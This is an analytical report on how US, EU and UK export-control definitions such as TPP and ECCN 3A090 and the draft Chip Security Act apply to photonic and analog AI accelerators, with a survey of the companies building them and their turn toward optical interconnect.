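A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion MACs per second at 8 bits, or 150 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Chips that are not for data centers fall outside both paragraphs unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

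BIS adopted this scheme in October 2023. A commenter had warned that the rules were so complex that small firms might break them unknowingly or give up lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed that they were that complex, but said the new text simplified the calculations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The worry still seems reasonable for a company that builds optical processors, since even the simplified formula assumes that a chip has a bit length.

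Chips in 3A090.b need a license for the United Arab Emirates and three groups of countries, which include China and other states under a US arms embargo, with exceptions for some close partners. The list includes a worldwide license requirement for chips in 3A090.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained that this requirement had applied since January 31, 2025 to chips under a special presumption for foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies. For other 3A090.a chips, the requirement for the three country groups stayed in effect.

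The worldwide license requirement for ordinary exporters comes from a January 2025 rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended to regulate the "global diffusion" of advanced AI models and large chip clusters. BIS said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so an American company shipping a 3A090.a chip to Japan probably does not need a license in practice, although the requirement was still in the control list in August 2026. Sales to China need a license whether or not BIS enforces the rule.

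BIS can still require a license to sell a chip outside 3A090 to companies it has named, such as Huawei, or for some military and supercomputer uses. But an ordinary Chinese cloud company could usually buy the chip without a license.

### Does "digital" exclude an optical core?

A seller who wanted to stay outside the entry would argue that because the entry defines the chips it covers by their digital processing units, "performance" should mean the performance of those units alone. An optical core would then add nothing to TPP. A hybrid chip would be scored only on the small digital circuits that apply nonlinear functions and clean up the results, so nearly every photonic accelerator would score close to zero.

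BIS could answer that "digital" only determines which chips the entry covers, so one digital unit would be enough and everything on the chip would then count. The technical note defines TPP as "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", without repeating the word "digital", and defines a MAC by its arithmetic, D = A × B + C, without reference to the circuit that performs it. Lightmatter's processor and Lightelligence's PACE both have electronic dies in the package, so on this reading their optical arithmetic would count in full.

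Note 3 to the entry helps BIS somewhat, because it lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that 3A090 includes. However, an in-memory processor can be entirely digital, with logic gates beside the memory cells, so the note doesn't prove that BIS meant analog ones. Note 3 also refers to a note in entry 3A001.a for examples of integrated circuits. That older note includes optical and multichip integrated circuits, which makes it hard to argue that a photonic chip, or a package of several dies, is not an integrated circuit.

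The list in Note 3 does not name photonic processors, but the omission probably does not exempt them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined a similar case, in which BIS left central processing units (CPUs) out of the 3A090 list but included them in a weaker entry that it updated at the same time. CSET inferred that BIS either did not mean to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years. It still concluded that the text as written requires a license for a CPU above the thresholds. Three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full license for China, and 13 Intel Xeon processors appeared to qualify for an expedited procedure.

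If an unlisted CPU is covered, an unlisted photonic chip can be too. But everyone agrees that a CPU is digital, so CSET's finding shows only that the list is open-ended, not that it covers chips that may not be digital. A minor point against the open-ended reading is that Note 4 mentions circuits "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3", which suggests that Note 3 can exclude something. Note 3 has no excluding words, so I would guess that the reference to it is left over from earlier numbering.

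The broader reading fits the definition's wording better, and BIS has the stronger position in practice. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that agency actions ordinarily get, and an exporter can face civil penalties even for an honest mistake. A company with a fast photonic chip would therefore take a real risk by relying on the narrow reading.

A chipmaker could ask BIS, which classifies products on request. BIS sends its answers to the applicant and does not normally publish them, so it may already have ruled on an optical or analog accelerator, though no such ruling is well known. CSET found that BIS had not even clarified its position on CPUs.

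Some hardware falls outside both readings. A photonic die sold without its electronic die has no digital processing unit, so a company could ship the two separately and have a third party join them abroad. The optical core of a free-space system like Lumai's is a box of lenses, panels and detectors, which may not be an integrated circuit. In that case, only the ordinary chips around it would get a TPP score.

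### The bit length of an analog signal

Calculating TPP also requires a bit length, which the list defines as the "largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". In an optical core, the inputs to the multiplication are a beam of light and a transmission setting, and neither has a bit length. The obvious substitute is the resolution of the converters that produce them, so with 8-bit converters the operation would count as 8-bit.

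A seller might prefer to count effective bits, which are lower because they account for noise. BIS rejected that measure for fast analog-to-digital equipment in entry 3A002.h, where resolution is the number of output bits. That note applies only to its own entry, but it suggests how BIS would treat a photonic chip. Under the same rule, PACE's average accuracy of 7.61 bits would not lower its score.

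The definition uses the larger bit length of the two inputs, which raises TPP for designs that feed numbers in one bit at a time. If a flash array stores 8-bit weights and receives 8-bit inputs one bit per cycle, each full MAC takes eight cycles. Every cycle still counts as 8-bit MACs, so TPP is eight times what the useful rate would give.

The TPP of a capacitor-based array is harder to determine because both inputs to each cell are single bits. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion one-bit cell operations per second has a TPP of 2,000 if each operation counts as a one-bit MAC. A full 8-bit product needs 64 cell operations, so the same chip performs about 15.6 trillion 8-bit MACs per second, for a TPP of 250. The list requires exporters to use the highest value when a chip handles several bit lengths, but it does not settle whether a one-bit cell operation is a MAC.

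A chip's classification also depends on its marketing, because the list defines the peak rate as the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. A chip with 200 trillion MACs per second scores 3,200 if the brochure describes 8-bit operations and 6,400 if it describes 16-bit ones. A score of 6,400 puts the chip in 3A090.a whatever its performance density, while at 3,200 its status depends on that density.

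### Scores for real chips

A single 128 × 128 array at 1 GHz performs about 16.4 trillion MACs per second, which is a TPP of 262 at 8 bits. It would have to run at about 18 GHz to reach a TPP of 4,800. At 1 GHz and 8 bits, a chip would need about 300,000 cells to reach that level, equivalent to one array of roughly 548 × 548.

The scores below come from company figures and assume that optical and analog MACs count.

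| Chip | Published figure | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence PACE | 64 × 64 array, 3-nanosecond cycle | About 22 |
| Mythic M1076 | 25 TOPS | 200 |
| Lightmatter processor | 65.5 TOPS at 16 bits | About 1,050 or 2,100 |
| EnCharge EN100 | More than 200 TOPS | Just over 1,600 |
| Neurophos (claimed design) | A million cells at 100 GHz | 800,000 at 4 bits |

PACE's score assumes 8-bit weights and would be only 66 even at 1 GHz. Mythic, an American company, stores weights in flash cells, and its chip is for cameras and other small devices.

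Lightmatter's chip has a TPP of about 2,100 if each of its 65.5 trillion operations is a full MAC. If the company counts a MAC as two operations, the TPP is about 1,050, which is below every threshold. The company describes the operations as 16-bit, and describing them as 8-bit would halve both scores.

At a total processing performance of 2,100, the classification of Lightmatter's processor depends on its performance density. The processor would be in 3A090.a if its non-planar logic covered less than about 355 square millimeters, and in 3A090.b if it covered up to about 656. A 12 to 16 nm process fits roughly 30 million transistors per square millimeter, so the processor's 50 billion transistors would take up some 1,700 square millimeters. That would give a density of about 1.3, too low for either paragraph. On a 5 nm process the same transistors would fit into about 385 square millimeters,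 and the chip would be in 3A090.b. A successor with 2.3 times the throughput would reach 4,800 and be in 3A090.a at any density.

EnCharge AI, a California company, uses capacitor-based cells. It sells the EN100 for laptops and workstations, so the data-center exemption probably applies to the chip. If EnCharge marketed it for data centers, a TPP just over 1,600 would put it in 3A090.a, provided it had less than about 270 square millimeters of non-planar logic. A chip that fits on a laptop module could well be that small.

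The Neurophos design would have a TPP more than 160 times the threshold for 3A090.a, though the company has not shown such a chip working at scale. If it did, the chip would clearly be covered under the broader reading but exempt under the narrow one. BIS would be unlikely to accept that exemption.

The thresholds and scores apply to one integrated circuit at a time. Eight Lightmatter processors in one server would have a combined TPP of up to about 16,800, but none reaches 4,800 alone. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain a chip meeting the limits of 3A090.

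TPP also does not account for delays that slow a chip down. In its CPU calculations, CSET noted that the theoretical maximum assumes all data is ready and memory never causes a delay. Optical arrays often wait for new weights, so the gap between their peak and useful speed can be even larger. TPP therefore tends to overrate these chips, and a covered optical accelerator may be much less useful than a digital one with the same score.

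### Density on older processes

The list does not settle the performance density of a chip whose logic is all on planar processes. The formula divides by applicable die area, which includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors and is therefore zero for such a chip. An exporter could conclude that the chip has no performance density and cannot meet a density threshold. BIS could reply that density grows without limit as the area approaches zero, so the chip meets the 5.92 threshold.

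BIS probably excluded planar dies to stop designers from lowering a package's density by adding a large, cheap piece of old silicon. But the exclusion has an odd effect on photonic chips, which manufacturers usually make on older processes because the light-guiding structures are hundreds of nanometers wide. A package with a TPP of 2,000, a photonic die and a 200-square-millimeter controller has a density of 10 and is in 3A090.a if the controller has non-planar transistors. If the controller is made on a planar 28 nm process, the same package has no defined density.

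The exporter's view seems more natural, because a ratio with a zero denominator is undefined. Under that view, an all-planar chip with a TPP from 1,600 to just below 4,800 would need no license, though a dense digital chip in the same range would. The top of that range is close to the A100's nominal speed. At 4,800 and above, density is irrelevant, so planar chips need a license too.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, has its own paragraph, 3A090.c. That paragraph does not cover memory packaged with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing. An optical accelerator outside 3A090.a and .b could therefore carry advanced memory to China that BIS would control if shipped separately.

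### The foundry presumption

In January 2025, BIS added a presumption aimed at Chinese designers who order advanced chips from foreign foundries and misstate the chips' performance. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers. The exporter must overcome the presumption or get a license.

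The presumption is overcome if an approved or authorized designer attests that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits. It is also overcome if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and is packaged either by the foundry outside China and other arms-embargoed countries or by an approved packaging company. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

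The note gives no higher limit for 2028. One of its paragraphs, as printed, applies the presumption to packages *below* 30 billion transistors, which contradicts the other paragraphs and looks like a drafting error.

Foundries do not have to apply the presumption to photonic dies or many analog dies, because these use older processes, such as 90 nm for a photonic die or 40 nm for a flash array. Even at 16 nm, a single die will usually fall below the 30-billion-transistor threshold, because that many transistors would take about 1,000 square millimeters, more than a lithography machine can expose at once. The presumption does cover a package like Lightmatter's, whose electronic dies contain 50 billion transistors.

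For a package like that, an American or European designer can simply attest to the TPP. Until the end of 2026, any designer based in Taiwan or a listed partner country counts as authorized if it has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS. After that, it must also have applied for approved status, and the authorization lapses 180 days after the application. PRIA's *More Time for Techies* (2026) reports that BIS moved this deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026 and expected the change to bring in 20 more approved designers.

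A company's attestation depends on how it interprets the definition of total processing performance (TPP). A photonic startup that believes only digital units count could honestly attest to a TPP near zero, and the foundry could ship the chip.

### Older entries for optical and neural hardware

Control list entry 4A004, which long predates 3A090, covers systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, with no performance threshold. Exporting them to China requires a license on national security grounds, as does exporting them to many other countries that are not close US allies. If a photonic accelerator legally counted as an "optical computer", it would be controlled regardless of its speed.

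Today's hybrid photonic chips probably do not meet the definition of an optical computer. An optical computer must use light to represent data, and its computational logic elements must be based on "directly coupled optical devices". That wording fits an old research goal, a computer whose optical gates drive one another without electronics in between. Hybrid chips use light to represent data for part of each calculation. Inside PACE, light passes straight from the input modulators to the weight elements, so a regulator could call those devices directly coupled, but the signal returns to electronic form after each matrix product. Lightmatter's chip, which weights and accumulates electronically, is even further from the definition.

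A diffractive network fits the definition of an optical computer better, because light passes from one patterned plate to the next without conversion, but it is doubtful whether a passive plate is a "logic element". Analog in-memory chips use no light, so they can't be optical computers.

Some of these chips might count as neural computers, which the regulations define as devices that mimic neurons and can change the weights and number of their connections based on previous data. An array that adjusted its own conductances during training would come close to meeting this definition, but a chip that only runs trained models would not. The list also has entries for analog and hybrid computers, 4A101 and 4A102, but these concern missiles, according to Base's *Computers*, an index of the category.

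Entry 3A001 covers individual chips, and one of its items is "neural network integrated circuits", again with no threshold. Read literally, that item would cover every AI accelerator, but BIS must apply it more narrowly, since Nvidia sold A100s in China without a license until the US government stopped it in August 2022. An analog chip maker can reasonably expect the same treatment, though nothing in the text guarantees it.

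Another item in 3A001 covers optical integrated circuits designed for "signal processing". In an older edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List*, the chip must have an internal laser diode, among other features, so a photonic accelerator with an external laser is not covered. One with built-in lasers might be covered if matrix multiplication counts as signal processing. That is arguable, since the definition covers filtering, convolution and similar transformations of signals from outside the device.

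In 2023, BIS added paragraph 3A001.z, which covers any item in 3A001 that meets the "performance parameters" of 3A090. TPP and performance density are performance parameters, but having a digital processing unit arguably isn't. An optical circuit that 3A001 already lists could therefore come under the AI chip rules if its TPP reached 4,800, even if it had no digital processing unit.

Fast components can also subject an accelerator to controls that BIS wrote for other purposes. Entry 3A002.h covers modules that convert analog signals to 8 bits or more at over 1.3 billion samples per second and then output, store or process the data. The limit applies to the fastest single channel unless the channels are interleaved. Lightmatter's arrays run at 1 GHz or less, so they stay below the limit.

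The 128 × 128 array that needs 18 GHz to reach a TPP of 4,800 would exceed the entry's limit if it converted every result at 8 bits. Its designer could avoid the entry by summing the output of 15 cycles before each conversion or by using 7-bit converters. The entry's examples are digitizers and data acquisition cards, so an AI accelerator would be an odd fit, but a cautious exporter would check whether the entry applies.

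Paragraph 3A001.i covers certain modulators for analog signals that work at 20 GHz or more, lose no more than 3 decibels of light and need only a low drive voltage. The lithium niobate modulators that some laboratories use for fast weight updates could qualify as separate components.

### The EU and UK lists

The EU's list is Annex I to its 2021 dual-use regulation, and the UK keeps a separate list with the same structure. Both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common export controls, so they contain the same entries for optical computers, neural computers and neural network circuits, with the same uncertainties. Exporting a listed item from the EU to any destination requires an authorization, although a general authorization covers most exports to close partners such as the United States and Japan.

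BIS introduced 3A090 in 2022 outside the Wassenaar process, and neither the EU nor the UK copied it at the time. The European Commission's 2025 update of Annex I added some advanced computing circuits, including field-programmable logic devices. It is less clear whether the new entries cover AI accelerators, especially optical ones. National governments can also require a license for unlisted goods in some cases, such as when they suspect a military use in a country under an arms embargo.

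For a company like Lumai, the definition of an optical computer may therefore matter more than TPP. Lumai's beams pass directly from the source through the weights to the detectors, but electronic circuits do the rest of the work. The company can therefore make much the same argument as the makers of hybrid chips.

American export controls cover some foreign-made chips, so a European photonic chip that met the 3A090 thresholds could need an American license for export to China. The dispute over the meaning of "digital" would apply to that chip too.

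### Covered products under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Congress has not yet passed, takes its scope from these same entries. The May 2025 bill text on Huizenga's House website covered chips classified under 3A090 or 3A001.z, computers under 4A090 or 4A003.z, and products in any "successor or substantially similar" classification. The July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee files kept that list but let the Secretary of Commerce narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centers. Neither version would have covered an optical chip that BIS had not placed in one of these classifications.

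Huizenga's June 2026 text is broader. It covers 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z (an encryption entry that also covers chips with AI-level performance) and related entries, as well as "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Because that phrase compares products rather than classification numbers, a photonic accelerator that does a GPU's work in a data center is a plausible functional equivalent even if BIS has never listed it. The Commerce Department would decide how close to a GPU it must come in speed, precision or software, which is still an open question.

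The June text also excludes CPUs, which settles for the Act the question BIS left open for 3A090. It excludes network switches whose main function is routing traffic, so an optical switch would not need a security mechanism. It excludes products that are not for data centers, which would exempt the EN100 in a laptop. It has no specific exclusion for optical or analog processors.

The Act would require Commerce to revise the definition routinely, but only to keep it limited to data-center products. Commerce could add an optical chip that BIS had not listed only by relying on the phrase about functional equivalents, which the final text may omit. Without that phrase, the Act would cover an optical accelerator only if the chip met the performance thresholds in the export control list.

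## What have American and European companies built?

No American or European company is selling optical or analog accelerators to data centers in volume. In 2025, Lightmatter described the most complete photonic processor published so far, and its roadmap schedules optical computing products for 2030 or later. Q.ANT, a German company, has installed photonic processors at two supercomputing centers and a cloud provider, but these handle only selected calculations alongside ordinary chips. Analog companies mostly design chips for laptops, cameras and other small devices.

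The table places each company's hardware at one of four stages. The first is a laboratory result, which shows that some components or a small array can do the arithmetic. The second is a working prototype, a complete system that runs useful neural networks. The third is installation at a customer, and the fourth is sale in volume, which none of these companies has reached.

| Company | Hardware | Stage | Best evidence |
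|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter (US) | Envise photonic processor | Working prototype | Peer-reviewed paper by its own staff |
| Q.ANT (Germany) | Photonic co-processor | Installed at customers | Evaluation at a supercomputing center |
| LightOn (France) | Optical co-processor with fixed random weights | Installed at a customer, then dropped | Company paper |
| Lumai (UK) | Free-space optical processor | Working prototype | Company claims |
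| Neurophos (US) | Dense optical modulators | Laboratory result | Company claims |
| Opticore (US) | Array with weights streamed as light | Laboratory result | Technical paper |
| Microsoft (US, UK) | Analog optical computer | Laboratory result | Peer-reviewed paper by its own staff |
| IBM (US, Switzerland) | Phase-change memory chips | Working prototype | Peer-reviewed papers by its own staff |
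| EnCharge AI (US) | Capacitor-based chip for laptops | Working prototype | Company figures |
| Mythic (US) | Flash-based chip for cameras | Installed at customers in small numbers | Company figures |
| Sagence AI (US) | Flash-based chip for data centers | Laboratory result | Company claims |

### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter grew out of a photonics laboratory at MIT in 2017. In April 2025, its team described a photonic processor in the journal *Nature*. It packages six chips: four photonic cores, each with a 128 × 128 array, and two electronic control dies stacked with them. Each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimeters, or about 350 square millimeters (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*).

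The team ran existing types of neural network on the processor without retraining them to tolerate analog errors. Lightmatter lists five:

- ResNet, which classifies images
- BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text and answers questions about it
- a network that picks out the pixels belonging to a pet in a photograph
- a program that plays Atari games
- nanoGPT, a small text generator trained on about a megabyte of Shakespeare

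These are small models. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a large language model with 100 billion.

Nick Harris, Lightmatter's chief executive, writes that the processor came close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. This seems truer for images than for language. According to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, the processor reached 90 percent of a conventional chip's accuracy in classifying images but just under 30 percent on natural-language questions. The low figure may come from one difficult test, since the processor also classified film reviews. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Photonic chips developed to improve computing speed and reduce power consumption*, José Capmany, who studies optical communications at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, likewise judged the results on transformers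 "not yet fully competitive".

Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts, or about 0.84 trillion per watt. Nvidia's A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws up to 400 watts, or about 0.78 trillion per watt. If Lightmatter counts a whole multiply-accumulate as one operation, its chip is about twice as efficient as the A100, but even then it is less than half as fast. The A100's power figure also includes its high-bandwidth memory, which the Lightmatter package doesn't have.

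Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena who was not involved in the work, gave a much more favorable estimate. He calculated that the processor is three times faster and ten times more energy efficient than an A100, and comparable to the newer H100, according to heise online. The peak figures don't support those ratios, so he may have compared something else, such as the delay on a single small task. He also said Lightmatter had not disclosed enough for outsiders to evaluate the technology conclusively.

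Lightmatter's website lists Envise's efficiency as 262 trillion operations per watt, about 300 times what the published measurements of its speed and power imply. The number is probably the speed of a planned larger processor, labeled with the wrong unit, because a 512 × 512 array running at 1 gigahertz would perform 262 trillion MACs per second.

According to Dumé, the team says the design could grow to 512 × 512 on a single die. At the density of the current cores, an array that size would cover about 5,600 square millimeters, more than six times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Lightmatter would have to shrink the components considerably or use several wavelengths in each one. Capmany named scaling, noise and a ceiling on optical power as the main limits. Silicon starts to distort light when too much of it passes through a waveguide, so designers cannot simply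 use a brighter laser.

### Q.ANT's installed systems

Q.ANT, a 2018 spin-off of the German laser manufacturer Trumpf, builds photonic chips from thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change quickly under a voltage. Its first system started work at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich in July 2025 (*German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor*, Optics and Photonics News). The second generation followed there in March 2026, and Q.ANT also has processors at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. *Photonische Prozessoren* (manage it, 2026) reports a new photonic test system at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

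The supercomputing centers are research users. Q.ANT's first commercial customer is the German cloud provider IONOS, which agreed in May 2026 to offer the processors to its own clients. By late November, the IONOS pilot included more than 30 engineering teams, according to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026), a Russian trade report. Arnold (2026), in *Photonische ICs*, also describes second-generation processors in standard server modules at Q.ANT's first customers. In commercial deployment, Q.ANT is ahead of every other photonic computing company on the list.

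The company's performance claims are much weaker evidence. Peddie reports in *Remember optical computing?* that the Leibniz center's chairman found the processor roughly 50 times faster than conventional electronics at matrix multiplication. But Q.ANT's (2026) announcement of the IONOS agreement said the center had measured up to 50 times the performance of Q.ANT's own first-generation processor. Peddie's later update gives the same comparison, along with 25 times faster image classification and a sixth of the energy use. The 50-fold gain is therefore almost certainly over a slow predecessor, not a GPU.

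The first generation was very slow for an AI chip. Q.ANT's early roadmap put it at about 100 million operations per second, so a 50-fold gain would bring the second generation to 5 billion, against the A100's 624 trillion at 8 bits. Q.ANT objects to such comparisons because one optical step can evaluate a nonlinear function that takes a digital chip many steps. But even if each optical operation replaced a thousand digital ones, the second-generation processor would do less than 1 percent of the A100's work. It uses about 30 watts, against 700 to 1,000 for recent Nvidia chips, but that is impressive only if speed is ignored.

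Q.ANT's energy claims became more modest during 2026. In March, it said that photonic architectures could cut the power used per workload by up to 90 times. In May, it cited internal tests showing up to 30 times better efficiency than conventional processors. In June, it called the 30-fold gain a target "at the photonic circuit level", which excludes much of the surrounding digital system. In November, chief executive Michael Förtsch said that computer simulations of photonic processors working with CPUs and GPUs showed a four- to fivefold energy saving, and that Q.ANT had not yet demonstrated it on real hardware.

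Q.ANT has run several real models. In June it demonstrated a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and TiRex, a network that forecasts time series. Earlier in the year, the software company Daisytuner compiled an object detection model from PyTorch, a standard programming framework, for Q.ANT's processor. Q.ANT called this the first such compilation for photonic hardware, although Lightmatter had said in 2025 that developers could program its chip with PyTorch.

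On November 17, 2026, Q.ANT presented its next processor, Gen 2+, together with an AMD GPU running a language model. The photonic chip performs Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies. In the demonstration, these replaced one of the model's attention layers, which work out how the words in a text relate to each other. A Fourier transform suits optics because its weights never change. However, GPUs also have a fast method for it, and the substitution changes the model. Google researchers tried the same substitution on ordinary chips in 2021 and gained speed but lost some accuracy. Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine Gen 2 and Gen 2+ processors in the second half of 2027.

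Förtsch has said that the return on investment for language-model inference remains elusive, according to Peddie. Q.ANT instead targets images, video, physics simulations and sensor data. The admission is significant because language models account for much of the demand for AI chips, and a seller has good reason to claim that market if it can.

Q.ANT's manufacturing is more relevant to chip governance than the current speed of its processors. It converted an existing 90 nm research line in Stuttgart for €14 million, while a new commercial factory would have cost billions. The line can start 1,000 wafers a year. Peddie estimates that this yields 50,000 to 60,000 chips but only 100 to 500 servers, so either most of the chips never reach a server or something other than wafers limits production. Förtsch says Q.ANT could take an order for 100,000 processors, though he is not sure its suppliers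 could keep up. If such chips ever became competitive, many older factories could probably be adapted to make them.

### Other optical computers

Neurophos, based in Austin, Texas, makes the largest claims. It raised $110 million in January 2026 to build the dense modulator arrays described earlier. The company says its first processor will perform 235 quadrillion operations per second on 675 watts, compared with about 9 quadrillion on 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200. The claimed efficiency is about 350 trillion operations per second per watt, over 400 times what Lightmatter measured, although at lower precision. Neurophos has demonstrated its modulators but not a complete processor, and it expects to have systems in mid-2028. The 8-bit converters alone could exceed the power budget at the clock speeds it proposes.

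Lumai raised more than $10 million in 2025 for its free-space processor, which it says will deliver 50 times the performance of silicon-only accelerators at a tenth of the power. No independent measurement supports that claim. Opticore's 256 × 256 array, which Hamerly reported in 2026, has four times as many cells as one of Lightmatter's cores, but it is not a complete accelerator. Akhetonics, a German company that wants to make even the memory optical, had raised only €6 million by 2024.

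*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, describes a Microsoft machine that sends light from tiny LEDs through a panel of weights to a set of detectors. Analog electronics apply the nonlinear function and feed the result back to the LEDs, and the loop repeats until the values stop changing. The signal stays analog throughout the loop, so the machine doesn't have to convert between analog and digital at every step. This only works for models designed to settle on a stable answer in this way, which excludes today's standard language models.

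The Microsoft prototype has 256 weights. The team reused the hardware to run networks of 4,096 weights that classified small images of digits and clothing. The team also used the prototype to solve optimization problems, including one on settling financial transactions that it developed with the bank Barclays. It projects that a larger machine would reach about 500 trillion operations per watt, over 100 times the efficiency of leading GPUs. The experiment is peer-reviewed, but the projection assumes hardware at a scale nobody has built.

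LightOn, a company in Paris, built a photonic processor that was installed in Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, around the end of 2021, but its uses were limited. Brossollet, Cappelli and colleagues (2021), in *LightOn Optical Processing Unit*, called it the first photonic AI accelerator on the market and gave its speed as 1,500 trillion operations per second. The device scattered light through a material that mixed the beams at random, so its weights were fixed and unknown in advance. It could compress data but could not run an ordinary trained model. LightOn has since moved its business to generative AI software.

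### Analog chips

IBM has the best peer-reviewed results for analog in-memory computing. In 2023, its researchers described two chips that store weights in phase-change memory. One has 64 cores and reached 92.8 percent accuracy on a standard test that sorts small images into ten classes. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* cites this chip as evidence that crossbar arrays can run deep networks.

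In the other project, researchers spread a speech recognition network with 45 million weights across five chips and nearly matched the digital version's accuracy. They measured up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt on the chip, about eight times the A100's peak 8-bit efficiency. But some of the digital processing ran off the chip, so the comparison overstates the chip's advantage. IBM has not turned either chip into a product.

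EnCharge AI, a spin-off from Princeton University, raised more than $100 million in February 2025 and announced its EN100 chip that May. By the company's figures, the laptop version performs over 200 trillion operations per second on about 8 watts, and a workstation card with four chips reaches about 1,000 trillion. The laptop version's claimed efficiency, about 25 trillion operations per second per watt, is roughly twice the best figure for the IBM chips. The card's memory bandwidth is a bottleneck, at 272 gigabytes per second compared with more than 3,000 for an H100. A model with 100 billion 8-bit weights, all used for every token, would therefore produce fewer than three tokens per second for a single user.

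Mythic had raised about $160 million for its flash-based chips when it ran out of cash in November 2022. It restarted as a much smaller company with $13 million in March 2023 and raised another $125 million in December 2025, this time with data centers among its targets. Its existing product, the M1076, performs only 25 trillion operations per second. Mythic claims its next generation will be up to 100 times more energy efficient than GPUs, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

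Rain AI, a California startup, had early backing from Sam Altman and a 2019 letter of intent from OpenAI to buy $51 million of its chips. It began with analog hardware modeled on the brain and later switched to digital in-memory computing. In 2025, it was looking for a buyer after a planned funding round collapsed.

Two newer companies have attracted money or attention without showing a data-center product. Sagence AI, which uses flash cells, launched publicly in late 2024 and claimed it could run a 70-billion-weight language model on a tenth of the power of leading GPUs. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025, before it had a chip, to develop computers that use the physics of analog circuits. Other companies, such as d-Matrix in California and Axelera AI in the Netherlands, also advertise in-memory computing but do the arithmetic digitally, so export rules apply to their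 chips as they do to other digital chips.

### Missing benchmarks

MLPerf is the industry's main benchmark for AI hardware. Companies run the same models to a set accuracy, and the organizers publish the speeds, sometimes with power measurements, after other participants review the submissions. No photonic or analog accelerator from any of these companies is known to have an official MLPerf result. IBM's speech recognition experiment used a network from the MLPerf suite, but the researchers did not submit their results.

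The lack of MLPerf entries by now counts somewhat against the larger claims, because a company that could beat a GPU at a standard task would gain a great deal from proving it. A startup might still reasonably skip MLPerf, since preparing an entry takes a lot of engineering time and several of these chips are too small for the data-center tests. The nearest substitute for an MLPerf entry is the evaluation at the Leibniz center, and its published figures compare one Q.ANT processor with another.

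### The turn to interconnect

Several companies that planned to compute with light now sell, or want to sell, hardware that moves data between ordinary chips. Lightmatter is the clearest case. It presented its Envise chip in 2020, a year before it introduced Passage, its interconnect. In an interview with Optics and Photonics News, it still listed Envise first among its three product lines, and in March 2024 MIT News described Envise and Passage as its first products. By April 2025, when Lightmatter published details of its processor, it said it was "fully committed" to connecting chips.

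Lightmatter's roadmap now has interconnect products for 2026, 2027 and 2028, with Envise in the last stage, from 2030. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* likewise describes the company's recent products as overwhelmingly for interconnect. Lightmatter has raised $850 million at a valuation of $4.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Lightmatter shows new type of computer chip* (2025). Little of that valuation can reflect sales of photonic processors. The company signed manufacturing partnerships with GlobalFoundries and Amkor in 2024 and showed four racks of production interconnect hardware in 2025.

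Celestial AI, another American company, raised $56 million in 2022 with plans for an AI accelerator called Orion. It later concentrated on the optical links it had developed for that chip, and in late 2025 the chipmaker Marvell agreed to buy it for $3.25 billion. Salience Labs, a British company, started with photonic processors and now develops optical switches, which redirect light between chips without converting it into electrical signals. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*), and iPronics, a Spanish maker of programmable photonic chips, are also developing optical switches. PsiQuantum's laboratory switch has eight ports, while the mirror-based switches Google uses have 136.

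Companies have commercial reasons to build optical links rather than photonic processors. An optical link has to deliver the same bits that went in, which any customer can check, and it works with the chips and software the customer already owns. A photonic processor has to match a GPU's accuracy on every model, and Q.ANT acknowledges that models written only for GPUs need adapting to use one well. Companies with large GPU clusters also urgently need better links.

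These decisions are strong evidence about the near-term market, because Lightmatter knows more than any outsider about what its processor can do and has chosen not to sell it for at least five years. They are weaker evidence about what optical processors can physically do, because investors may have followed cloud companies' spending on networks, and Lightmatter could return to computing with better components. Other investors are still funding optical computing, with $110 million for Neurophos and about $80 million in total for Q.ANT. Marvell paid more than 15 times that combined amount for one interconnect company.

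Peddie counts roughly six companies that compute with light and at least ten that work on interconnect. He says that four of five photonic computing companies are European, and attributes this to public grants that allow ten-year development times. His list leaves out Neurophos and Opticore in the United States and Lumai in Britain, and still counts Salience Labs as a computing company, so Europe's lead is smaller than he suggests.

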